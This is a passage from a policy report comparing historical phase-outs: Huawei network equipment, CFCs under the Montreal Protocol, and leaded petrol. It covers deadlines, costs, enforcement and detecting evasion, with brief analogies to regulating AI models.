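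With about a year to go, it is also unclear how much Huawei equipment remains. Operators report their progress to the government, and the regulator Ofcom collects information to check compliance, according to its *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003*. Neither the government nor Ofcom publishes a running count like the FCC's. EE's new coverage suggests progress in its core, but it is not evidence of how many Huawei radios are still on masts, at EE or elsewhere.

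### Germany's agreement with its operators

Germany tried to get most of the security benefit while leaving most of the hardware in place. In July 2024 the Interior Ministry reached agreements with the country's main mobile operators, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The operators agreed to have no Huawei or ZTE components in their 5G cores by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also replace the Chinese software that engineers use to configure and monitor the rest of the 5G network, but they can keep Chinese radios on their masts.

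This cost the operators little, since they had already largely chosen other suppliers for their 5G cores. But it may not solve the problem. Replacing the management software removes one way for the manufacturer to reach the radios, but they still need the manufacturer's software updates.

The German government now seems to share this doubt. In early November 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Interior Ministry was preparing wider restrictions. The federal network regulator was considering whether to classify 5G base stations, the radio equipment at each mast, as especially sensitive for the first time. Semlali (2026) relayed the story in *L'Allemagne envisage d'élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois* and noted that the parts of Huawei's and ZTE's base stations do not always work with other makers' equipment. A ban on some functions could therefore force operators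 to replace whole stations.

As of early December, this is still a plan. If it goes ahead, operators that treated the 2024 agreement as permission to keep their radios will have to start a second removal. Spain and Germany are the EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers, and Spain has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026).

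### The European Union's proposal

Differences like these are one reason the European Commission wants a common rule. In 2020 the EU agreed a "toolbox" of measures for 5G security, but left each country to apply them. On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would give the EU power to exclude suppliers from critical networks.

According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), the Commission, or at least three member states, would be able to request a joint assessment of the risks in a supply chain, including which digital assets matter most. Once the EU published a list of high-risk suppliers, mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from the key assets in their networks.

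Whether 36 months is realistic depends on what counts as a key asset. Britain allowed nearly three and a half years for the core alone, and BT still missed the deadline. If the definition includes base stations, operators across Europe would have three years to do what British operators were given more than seven years to do. They would also compete for crews and parts, as the American carriers did, although they could start preparing before the EU publishes its list.

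In a study commissioned by seven operators, GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade association, estimated that replacing equipment from risky vendors would cost about €35 billion. According to Telecompaper's *EU operators estimate cost of replacing risky network vendors*, that includes €16–22 billion for mobile networks, up to €5 billion for fixed networks and €9–12 billion for the transport networks that link them. In September, 17 chief executives warned that costs could reach €40 billion, as Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026) reported.

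These figures come from companies that would have to pay, so they are best read as an upper estimate. Over half the central figure could be for mobile networks, where equipment ages quickly and operators would have replaced much of it anyway. The extra cost of a ban is only the spending it brings forward, plus any higher prices and additional work.

Two Austrian operators told Xinhua, China's state news agency, something similar in *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026). One of them, Drei, said replacing equipment at several thousand sites would cost several hundred million euros. Drei was already installing a new core from Ericsson, so it mainly objected to losing the radios. Deutsche Telekom has urged the German government to resist the EU law, according to *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act* (Seyfferth, 2026).

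Governments have begun to soften the proposal. In late September they suggested making the 36-month limit flexible, depending on the level of risk, the state of the network and the alternatives available, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. Around the end of November they reportedly dropped a power to designate whole countries as cyber security risks, because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. The EU could still ban or remove equipment from individual companies, as Kitson (2026) reported in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*. The proposal is not yet law, so no European operator is under its deadline.

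### What a long deadline saves

Operators replace radios as they wear out or as new generations arrive, and a removal that follows this cycle wastes less equipment. Suppose an operator's Huawei radios each last eight years and are evenly spread in age, and the government bans new purchases. If the operator must remove them all immediately, it loses an average of four years' use from each, or half of what it paid. With a four-year deadline, half the radios wear out in time and the others lose an average of two years, so the operator loses an eighth of what it paid. With an eight-year deadline, it loses nothing because every radio wears out in time.

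In this simple example, the first four years of delay save three times as much as the next four. The saving also depends on the ban on purchases, because an operator that could keep buying Huawei radios would reach the deadline with as many nearly new ones as it had at the start.

However, a slower removal leaves radios that the government distrusts in the network for longer. Until the work is done, operators need Huawei's updates, spare parts and technical support, which a crisis with China could cut off or turn into a means of attack. Britain has some protection because a dedicated centre has examined Huawei's code since 2010, but Britain's own advisers lost confidence in inspection for newer products.

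Giving each part of the network its own deadline is better than setting one date for everything. It can be worth spending heavily to remove a core early even when it isn't worth spending the same amount to retire thousands of radios midway through their working lives.

AI models have a much shorter replacement cycle than network equipment, because developers release new ones every few months. A company that already tests and adjusts its software for each new model could change suppliers at its next upgrade for little extra cost. The models with the most control over other systems would be the first to remove, but they would probably also take the longest to replace, as BT's core network did.

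## CFCs

Governments banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) whoever made them, so users could not just change suppliers, as Huawei's customers did. Each industry had to find a different substance or another way of doing the job. Even so, industrial countries stopped almost all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries followed by 2010. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty behind the ban, said 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out.

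Old foam and equipment still contain CFCs, and some factories went on making them illegally after 2010. Governments also have to remove two generations of substitutes.

### Why each use was a separate problem

Chemists working for General Motors developed CFCs in the late 1920s to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household when a refrigerator leaked. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, so other industries adopted them. But because they are so unreactive, they last for decades in the air. They eventually reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

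By the 1980s CFCs had five main uses, and each needed something different from a substitute:

- Refrigerators and air conditioners move heat by letting a fluid evaporate in one place and turning it back to liquid in another. A new fluid has to boil at a suitable temperature and work with the compressor's oil and seals. The gas that replaced CFC-12 in cars did not mix with the old mineral oil, so carmakers had to change the oil and redesign parts of the system.
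- Foam makers used CFC-11 to blow bubbles in plastic. In insulating foam the gas stays in the bubbles and slows the flow of heat. With a poorer gas, a refrigerator needs thicker walls or more electricity.
- In aerosol cans, CFCs only had to push out the hairspray or paint. Butane and similar gases did this more cheaply, but they burn, so factories needed fire protection. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, nine years before the treaty.
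- Electronics makers washed circuit boards in CFC-113, which dissolves grease without damaging plastic. None of it stayed in the finished product.
- Asthma inhalers used CFCs to carry a measured dose of medicine into the lungs. Patients breathe in the propellant, so any substitute had to go through safety tests and clinical trials.

One ban therefore meant a new filling line for a maker of hairspray and years of medical research for a drug company.

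### Controlling supply instead of users

Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Their governments could not have found every refrigerator and spray can, and the treaty did not require them to. It limited how much of each group of chemicals a country could produce and consume, and it defined consumption by a formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 has a consumption of 70 tonnes. A government can work this out using figures from only its chemical factories and customs service.

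Each limit applies to the combined total for a group of chemicals. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*, a country multiplies the tonnage of each substance by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of the harm a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11, and adds up the results within each group. CFC-113 has a potential of 0.8 and CFC-12 a potential of 1, so a country that gave up 100 tonnes of CFC-113 could keep another 80 tonnes of CFC-12 and still meet the limit. This let countries end the easiest uses first, without a regulator having to identify them.

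The formula counts new supply, so it leaves out gas already inside equipment and gas that technicians recover and reuse. A country could report zero consumption while millions of its refrigerators still ran on CFCs. This made the removal much less disruptive than a ban on use, but it left the old gas to leak.

Producers could have escaped the treaty by moving to countries outside it. Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) restricts trade with those countries, including trade in products that contain the chemicals. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its consumption. If the 50 tonnes in the earlier example went to a non-member, the exporting country's consumption would be 120 tonnes instead of 70. Staying outside the treaty meant losing both suppliers and customers, and eventually every country joined.

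### Deadlines that moved forward

The original treaty required industrial countries only to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In London in 1990 the members agreed to end it by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996, partly because the news about the ozone layer had got worse and work on substitutes had progressed quickly. The deadlines for removing Huawei equipment, by contrast, were pushed back.

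The treaty was also easy to tighten. Members can speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list through an "adjustment", which binds every member without a new round of ratification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. According to a United Nations handbook, members used both methods at the 1990 and 1992 meetings. If a law instead sets one date for everything, legislators have to reopen it whenever the facts change.

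Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year got about ten more years to phase them out. They had to freeze their consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. The delay was fair, since these countries had caused little of the damage, but it also gave smugglers a supply. American owners of older cars still needed CFC-12 in the mid-1990s, when a federal tax and the end of production had made it expensive. Smugglers brought in large amounts from countries where factories could still make it legally.

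The 1990 meeting also created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay developing countries' "incremental costs", the extra cost of changing over. According to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors pledged $5.14 billion from 1991 to 2025, and the fund approved $4.49 billion and disbursed $3.90 billion. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, and 86% of the projects were complete. They included new factory equipment and training for refrigeration technicians and customs officers.

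For comparison, the FCC's approved estimates for replacing Chinese equipment in American networks came to $4.98 billion, though the comparison is rough because the Multilateral Fund's spending spans 35 years of inflation and covers only extra costs. The fund helped to remove about 510,000 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. That is a little under $9 of approved funding per kilogram, including some money that went towards reducing chemicals that do not harm ozone.

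Funding looks tighter for the next few years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the negotiations that the treaty's technical panel estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. Members settled on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but it is only 57% of the panel's lower figure.

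### How the committees mapped the uses

The members asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) and its technical options committees to work out whether each industry could meet the dates. The committees covered refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and firefighting chemicals. Many of the people on them worked for companies that used the chemicals, and others came from government agencies and universities.

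A committee divided its sector into applications and asked, for each one, whether a substitute existed, whether people could buy it, and what would stop them from using it. "Refrigeration" included household refrigerators, supermarket display cases, refrigerated lorries and the large chillers that cool office buildings, and each could change at a different speed. The committee's answers formed a kind of dependency map, organised by type of use. The map did not show where any particular chiller was, but governments did not need to know that because the treaty controlled supply.

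People employed by an industry have a reason to exaggerate how difficult a change will be, but they are also the ones who know where the difficulties are. When several competing companies sat on a committee, one could point out that its own factory had already successfully made a change that another called "impossible". The committee system is still in use, and TEAP (2026) sets out each committee's findings separately.

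### Circuit boards and inhalers

Soldering leaves a sticky residue of flux, the chemical that helps solder bond to metal. In the mid-1980s most electronics makers washed it off with CFC-113 and expected the solvent to be hard to give up. American military standards called for such cleaning, and many civilian suppliers followed them.

The military, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and manufacturers ran joint tests to establish how clean a circuit board had to be, and the military then agreed to accept any cleaning method that met that standard. Some companies switched to water with detergent, and others to solvents made from orange peel. Many later adopted fluxes that leave so little residue that the board needs no washing. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million on solvent and waste disposal.

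Washing the boards was cheap and reliable, so engineers had little reason to question it until the ban forced them to. Early forecasters assumed that companies would have to buy another liquid to wash the boards, and overlooked the possibility of not washing them. Northern Telecom's savings were probably larger than average, since large companies had laboratories to test new methods and successful ones were keener to publish their results. Some cleaning was much harder to change. Russia kept an exemption for CFC-113 in its aerospace industry until the mid-2010s.

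That exemption came from a procedure the members had agreed on in 1992. A use counts as "essential" only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no feasible alternative exists. A government applies for a quantity of CFCs for a particular year, the technical panel reviews the application, and the members decide. An industry therefore cannot get a permanent exemption by arguing its case once.

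Inhalers received most of the exempted CFCs. Drug companies wanted to use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine, but the ingredients that kept the medicine evenly mixed in CFCs often did not dissolve in HFCs. Companies had to change the formulas, valves and seals and then win approval for each medicine separately. The United States first approved an HFC inhaler in 1996, after CFC production for most other uses had ended.

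The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ended sales of CFC inhalers containing albuterol, the most common emergency asthma drug, at the end of 2008. Cheap generic CFC inhalers disappeared, and patents protected the HFC versions that replaced them. Among privately insured Americans, the average amount a patient paid per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban, then fell to $21 by 2010. Use of the drug fell modestly. The FDA did not approve the first generic HFC version until 2020.

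Users of Primatene Mist, an inhaler sold without a prescription, fared worse. It left American shops at the end of 2011, and the FDA did not approve an HFC version until 2018. For seven years, anyone who could not easily see a doctor had no substitute.

The exemption protected patients from losing their medicine but did nothing about its price. Inhalers used a tiny share of the CFCs the world had once consumed, so extending the exemption for a few years, until generic makers could compete, would have done little harm to the ozone layer. Governments could also have subsidised the new inhalers for patients who paid for their own medicine.

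### Cost forecasts

Before the treaty, an American industry group valued equipment that relied on CFCs at more than $100 billion. The treaty let owners keep their equipment, and most of them replaced it when it wore out, so this figure is not a good estimate of the cost of a ban, although people often read it as one.

More careful forecasts also tended to be too high. In 1988 the EPA estimated that halving CFC use over ten years would cost about $3.50 per kilogram avoided. By the early 1990s the goal was complete elimination by 1996, which should have been harder, yet the agency's estimate had fallen below $2.50. Both figures are forecasts, so they show how quickly expectations changed, not what companies spent. In 1993 carmakers expected the rules to add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car, but a later estimate put the increase at $40 to $400.

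Cost forecasts for other environmental rules have also often been too high, but the rural carriers' early estimates for replacing Huawei equipment were far too low. One difference is that once chemists and engineers had found a new method, they could reuse it in thousands of factories, while every tower needed its own crew. The CFC forecasts also mostly counted costs to industry, so they would have missed what asthma patients later paid.

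### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 governments were reporting almost no CFC production. Checking those reports was possible because CFCs mix into the whole atmosphere and break down slowly, at a rate that scientists can estimate. At any time,

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + yearly loss

Around 2016 the air contained about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11. The gas has an average lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 4 parts per trillion break down each year. If the concentration falls by only 1 part per trillion in a year, something must be adding about 3.

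Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) did a fuller version of this calculation in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, using measurements from remote stations. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from an earlier average of 54,000 tonnes.

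Slower breakdown of the gas, or a change in how air moves between layers of the atmosphere, could have produced a similar pattern. Montzka and colleagues tested this with three-dimensional models and found that such changes might account for up to half of the apparent increase. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by 50%, as would be expected if emissions in the north had risen. After 2012, autumn air in Hawaii that was rich in other industrial gases from eastern Asia began to carry extra CFC-11 too. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain the rise, because the leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. The remaining explanation was new, unreported production.

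Researchers narrowed the search using data from two stations closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The stations recorded spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how researchers then used weather data to simulate the plumes' paths.

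Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (± 3,000) tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, which came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because many regions have no suitable monitoring station nearby.

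Air measurements cannot show which industry is responsible for emissions. However, the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants and increased inspections, but the inspectors found far less production than the measurements implied.

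Global emissions then fell to about 45,000 tonnes in both 2019 and 2020, according to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), prepared by the treaty's scientific panel. Eastern China accounted for around 60% of the fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points. The assessment concludes that most of the unexpected emissions had ended but that the data are too poor to tell whether all of them had.

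Some of the damage is still to come, because most of the CFC-11 used in insulating foam stays there for years. The illegal producers may have added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the stock that will slowly leak out. The original estimates of the emissions may also be too low. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) argues that CFCs break down faster than scientists had assumed, so emissions must have been larger to account for the amount in the air. It estimates unexpected emissions in 2014–2016 at about 23,000 tonnes a year for CFC-11 and 18,000 for CFC-12.

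The first paper about the increase appeared more than five years after it began, but emissions returned to their old level within about two years of that paper. The shortage of stations matters because finding the evasion was the slow part. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed adding stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on terms for the host countries. Reports and measurements also differ for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. Official figures implied global emissions of 2,200 tonnes in 2019, while air measurements implied about 17,200.

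A dangerous AI model would be harder to detect than illegal CFC-11, which leaks into air that anyone can sample. A copied model on a private server leaves no comparable trace, so inspectors would have to rely on company records, informants or indirect signs such as purchases of chips and electricity.

### What the ban left in place

In 2008 about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 remained in foams and equipment, mostly foams. That was about 26 times the amount escaping each year. A technician can pump the gas out of a chiller fairly easily, but recovering it from insulation means separating the foam from a demolished wall or scrapped refrigerator and treating it in a special plant, which often nobody pays for.

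Many countries are only now listing their used or unwanted chemicals. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the Multilateral Fund is supporting 127 developing countries as they draw up these inventories and plan how to collect and dispose of the chemicals. The inventories would have been cheaper to start while manufacturers were still selling the equipment and had records of their customers.

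Factories may also still make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. The treaty's negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). The trade publication Refindustry gives the paper's new figure as typically 3.6%, about seven times as much, and adds that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If this continues, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will return to its 1980 condition in 2073 instead of 2066. The exemption looked harmless in 1987 but has become a significant source of residual use, partly because factories use these feedstocks to make the substitutes for CFCs.

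### Substitutes that needed removing

The quickest replacements for CFCs in many refrigerators and foams were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to ozone because most of them break down before reaching the stratosphere. They still contain chlorine, so the members agreed to restrict them in 1992. Industrial countries had largely stopped using them by 2020, and developing countries are due to stop by 2030, apart from small amounts for servicing old equipment.

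Industry then moved to HFCs. These contain no chlorine, but some warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, countries agreed to reduce HFCs in steps, to 15–20% of earlier levels by the 2030s or 2040s. The 2022 scientific assessment estimated that compliance would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

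Some makers of air conditioners are now on their fourth family of chemicals, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which warm the climate very little. Several HFOs break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water. The assessment found concentrations of the acid generally well below known toxicity limits but called for further study.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that developing countries are removing two generations of CFC substitutes, HCFCs and HFCs, at once. According to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025), a review of that year, $57.8 million went to HCFC projects and $52.6 million to HFC projects. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that emissions of one HCFC used in foam started to rise again after 2017, and old foam in discarded refrigerators is one possible source. Inhaler makers, who spent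 years changing to HFCs, are having to replace their propellant again.

The HCFCs were still worth using, because waiting for a perfect refrigerant would have meant more years of CFCs, which were worse for both ozone and the climate. But a factory that changed from CFCs to HCFCs, then to HFCs, paid for new equipment and training each time. Some refrigerator makers avoided this by going straight to hydrocarbons such as isobutane in the 1990s, after engineers had shown that the small amount in a household refrigerator was safe enough. An organisation that replaces a banned AI model with the most similar one available also risks having to switch again, because whatever led to the ban may also apply to the replacement.

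### Was it only possible because there were few producers?

Sceptics think CFCs were an unusually easy case. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all of them, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies had resisted controls for years, but they began to support a ban once it would let them sell patented substitutes at higher prices, and they could afford the research. On this account, governments succeeded because the ban benefited the industry.

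Sceptics are partly right that the market for HFCs led to the treaty. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it later sold HFCs. But the treaty also helped to create that market. The main HFC for refrigeration was not in large-scale production when countries signed, and companies had little reason to build factories for it while CFCs were cheaper and legal. Most of the former demand for CFCs also went to alternatives that the producers did not control, such as butane in spray cans, water in electronics factories, hydrocarbons in foam and better maintenance of leaky equipment.

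The number of producers mattered more for enforcement. Governments could control a few large factories without knowing who bought the gas. Control became much harder in the CFC-11 episode, when the gas came from small illegal plants that had no reputation to protect and could sell to foam makers looking for a cheaper ingredient.

A few companies supply today's most capable AI models, as a few companies supplied CFCs in 1987, so a government could cut off all the models' users by dealing only with those companies. The effect would be much more sudden than it was with CFCs, because the owner of a refrigerator could keep running it for years after production ended, while a business that rents a model over the internet would lose it as soon as the supplier stopped. Models that people have already downloaded are more like the gas in old foam, which the ban did not reach.

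## Leaded fuel

Removing lead from petrol took about twice as long as ending CFC production, although refiners knew from the start how to make petrol without it. The United States first limited lead in 1973 and banned it from road fuel in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Most small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, which the United States plans to phase out by 2030.

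### What lead did in an engine

A petrol engine squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, then lights it with a spark. If part of the mixture ignites too early, the engine "knocks", which wastes power and can damage the engine. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knocking. From the 1920s, refiners raised octane cheaply by adding tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound. By about 1970, a gallon of American petrol typically contained 2.3 grams of lead, according to *EPA's Efforts to Reduce and End the Use of Lead in Gasoline* (1986), a fact sheet from GAO, Congress's audit office.

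Lead also protected the valves. Each time an exhaust valve closes, it presses against a metal ring called the valve seat, and deposits from leaded fuel reduced wear on the seat. Without them, a soft seat can wear away at high speeds (valve-seat recession) until the valve no longer closes properly.

Carmakers had relied on both effects, designing engines that needed high-octane petrol and often giving them soft valve seats. Refiners had bought less equipment for making high-octane petrol without additives. Filling stations needed separate tanks and pumps to sell unleaded petrol alongside leaded.

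### New pumps for new cars

American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to most new cars in the 1975 model year. Lead ruins a converter, so the EPA required all but the smallest filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from July 1974. New cars had filler openings too narrow for the nozzles on leaded pumps. Owners of older cars could keep buying leaded petrol until they scrapped their cars, so nobody had to convert an engine.

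Some drivers got around the narrow openings by using a funnel or widening the hole. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), the EPA's main economic analysis, reports that a 1983 agency survey found about 15.5% of vehicles that needed unleaded petrol running on leaded. In a car that was a recent model at the time, a converter ruined by lead let out six times as much unburned fuel as a working one. Drivers used leaded petrol to save money, since it sold for about seven cents a gallon less, although it was less than two cents cheaper to produce.

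This "misfuelling" was one reason the official forecasts of lead use were too low. When the EPA (1985) announced tighter limits, it expected lead use in 1988 to be 67% higher than it had predicted three years earlier.

The agency considered catching misfuellers through annual inspections. At $6.50 per vehicle, extending inspections to another 100 million vehicles would have cost about $650 million a year, more than the estimated cost of making refineries take nearly all the lead out of leaded petrol. Inspections would also have missed many offenders and done nothing about older cars that could legally use leaded fuel. Regulating refineries would remove the reason to misfuel, because leaded petrol with so little lead would cost more to make than ordinary unleaded. Users could similarly evade a ban on an AI model if they could still get it and it stayed cheaper than the legal ones.

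### The limits on refineries

In its first schedule, the EPA (1973) set a limit of 1.7 grams per gallon for 1975, falling to 0.6 grams in 1978. These were averages over all the petrol a refinery made in a quarter, including unleaded. The agency repeatedly postponed the limits, and binding ones took effect only in October 1979. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, give the later steps for large refineries:

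| From | Limit on lead | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 grams per gallon | all petrol |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon | leaded petrol only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per gallon | leaded petrol only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per gallon | leaded petrol only |
| January 1996 | ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles | – |

The 1982 limit looks looser than the one before it but was stricter in the long run. Under the 1979 rule,

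permitted lead per leaded gallon = 0.5 ÷ leaded share of output

A refinery that made half its petrol unleaded could put 1 gram of lead in each leaded gallon. If the leaded share fell to a quarter, it could put in 2 grams, so total lead use did not have to fall as drivers bought new cars that ran on unleaded. The 1982 rule ended this by limiting the lead in each leaded gallon.

The 1982 rule nearly weakened the limits on lead. The Reagan administration had promised to relieve business of regulation and was considering looser limits, which small refiners and lead manufacturers wanted. But new evidence of harm to health appeared, and several large refiners began to support the limits because they had already bought equipment to replace lead and did not want competitors to avoid the same expense. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the episode, argues that trading in lead rights made agreement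 possible because it let small refiners comply without buying equipment at once.

In March 1985 the EPA ordered the steepest cut, telling refiners to go from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.1 by the following January. The agency had modelled the industry and found that refiners could do this with existing equipment. Many had gained the skills and machinery they needed during a decade of making unleaded petrol, and would have found such a short deadline much harder to meet in 1975.

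### How refineries traded lead

From late 1982, a refinery could exceed the lead limit if it bought the difference from a refinery that had stayed below the limit. Suppose two refineries each make 100 million leaded gallons in a quarter under the 1.1-gram limit. Removing a gram of lead costs Refinery A half a cent and Refinery B two cents, because B's equipment is older.

- Without trading, each uses 110 million grams.
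- With trading, A cuts its petrol to 1.0 gram per gallon, which costs it an extra $50,000. It sells the unused 10 million grams to B at one cent each, for $100,000.
- B sells petrol with 1.2 grams per gallon. It pays A $100,000 and avoids $200,000 of its own costs.

Total lead use is still 220 million grams, but A is $50,000 better off and B $100,000.

In 1985 refineries could also "bank" unused lead allowances for later. A refinery that sold 100 million gallons at 0.3 grams per gallon, when the limit was 0.5, could save 20 million grams and use them in 1986 to sell the same amount at 0.3 grams instead of 0.1. Refiners banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the EPA had expected, so they made part of the cut before they had to. According to the GAO fact sheet, leaded petrol would probably average 0.2 to 0.3 grams per gallon in 1986 and 1987 as refiners used up these savings, so the cut was more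 gradual than the change in the official limits.

Newell and Rogers estimate that banking saved more than $225 million and that the whole system saved hundreds of millions. The total is uncertain because the EPA did not collect prices systematically. But refiners clearly found trading useful, since the share of lead they traded rose from about 7% in 1983 to over 50% in 1987.

The system also attracted businesses that the EPA had not expected. If a large filling station mixed 10 gallons of alcohol with 90 gallons of petrol containing 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, the blend contained 99 grams of lead. The limit for 100 gallons was 110 grams, so the station could sell credits for the other 11. About 600 such blenders were soon filing reports, often with errors, alongside some 250 refineries. Some sellers invented credits, which could be resold several times before anyone noticed. The EPA began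 auditing suspects and in 1987 proposed more than $54 million in penalties.

The limits accounted for about 36% of the decline in lead between 1979 and 1988, and the replacement of old cars accounted for most of the rest.

### What the EPA expected, and what happened to people's blood

Schwartz and colleagues compared the cost of the 1985 rule with its benefits. They estimated the cost using a model that found the cheapest way for refineries to meet demand, first under the old limit and then under the new one. These are their figures for 1986, in 1983 dollars:

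| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost of refining | 608 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Children's medical care and extra schooling | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Fewer illnesses and deaths from high blood pressure | 5,897 |

The maintenance savings alone exceeded the cost, because leaded fuel corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs. The figure for children was conservative. It was based on about $3,500 for each of some 172,000 children whom the rule would keep below the official danger level, and it left out any lasting damage to their intelligence.

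Three-quarters of the estimated benefits came from lower blood pressure, but the agency did not rely on that estimate in its decision because the research was too new. Without the blood-pressure benefits, the remaining benefits were still about three times the cost. Newell and Rogers later put the ratio of benefits to costs at roughly ten to one, which is plausible only if the blood-pressure benefits are included. Later research has supported the link between lead and high blood pressure.

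Average blood lead among American adults fell from 13.1 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–1980 to 2.76 in 1988–1994, according to *Public and occupational health risks related to lead exposure*. The share of young children with levels above 10 micrograms fell by 98% between the late 1970s and 1999–2002. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, written by two people who worked on the 1973 rule, attributes most of that fall to the reduction of lead in petrol, but notes that children were also getting less lead from food and paint.

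Other evidence makes it hard to attribute the fall to food and paint alone. In the 1970s blood lead rose each summer, when people drove more, and fell afterwards. Researchers also changed the mix of lead isotopes (forms of the metal with slightly different weights) in petrol so they could trace it in people's blood. Both kinds of evidence suggested that petrol supplied about half the lead in Americans' blood at the time. Blood lead has since fallen in every country covered by *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of studies worldwide, though many countries have no repeated measurements.

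### Did old engines fail?

Opponents of the phase-down warned that unleaded petrol would wreck older engines. Laboratory tests gave them some support, showing that an engine with soft valve seats could use up its margin for wear in as little as 7,000 miles of continuous driving at 70 miles an hour. But few people drive like that, and tests in ordinary use were more reassuring.

In the 1970s the US Army ran some 7,600 vehicles and other machines, including thousands of light military trucks with soft valve seats, on unleaded petrol for up to three years. It found three cases of valve-seat recession. The Postal Service also switched more than 1,500 heavy trucks without serious trouble, but those trucks had hardened seats, so the result is weak evidence about older engines. In an earlier test by Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, four of 64 cars on unleaded petrol needed new cylinder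 heads, compared with one of 64 on leaded. But six of the unleaded cars needed valve repairs, compared with sixteen of the leaded ones.

Farmers had more reason to worry, because a tractor or combine harvester can work near full power for hours. In 1985 the American Farm Bureau Federation asked for a delay until someone had studied farm machinery, according to the farm newspaper report *Tests show unleaded gas will hurt older machinery* (1985). The EPA had not studied farm machinery separately and agreed to do so with the Department of Agriculture.

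Garbak and Grinnell (1987), in *Effects of Using Unleaded and Low-lead Gasoline*, reported results for eight engines. On unleaded petrol, only the medium- and high-speed engines suffered valve-seat recession. With 0.1 grams of lead per gallon, none wore substantially. But Schoonveld, Riley and colleagues (1986), in *Exhaust Valve Recession with Low-Lead Gasolines*, had found that high-speed engines needed more lead than that.

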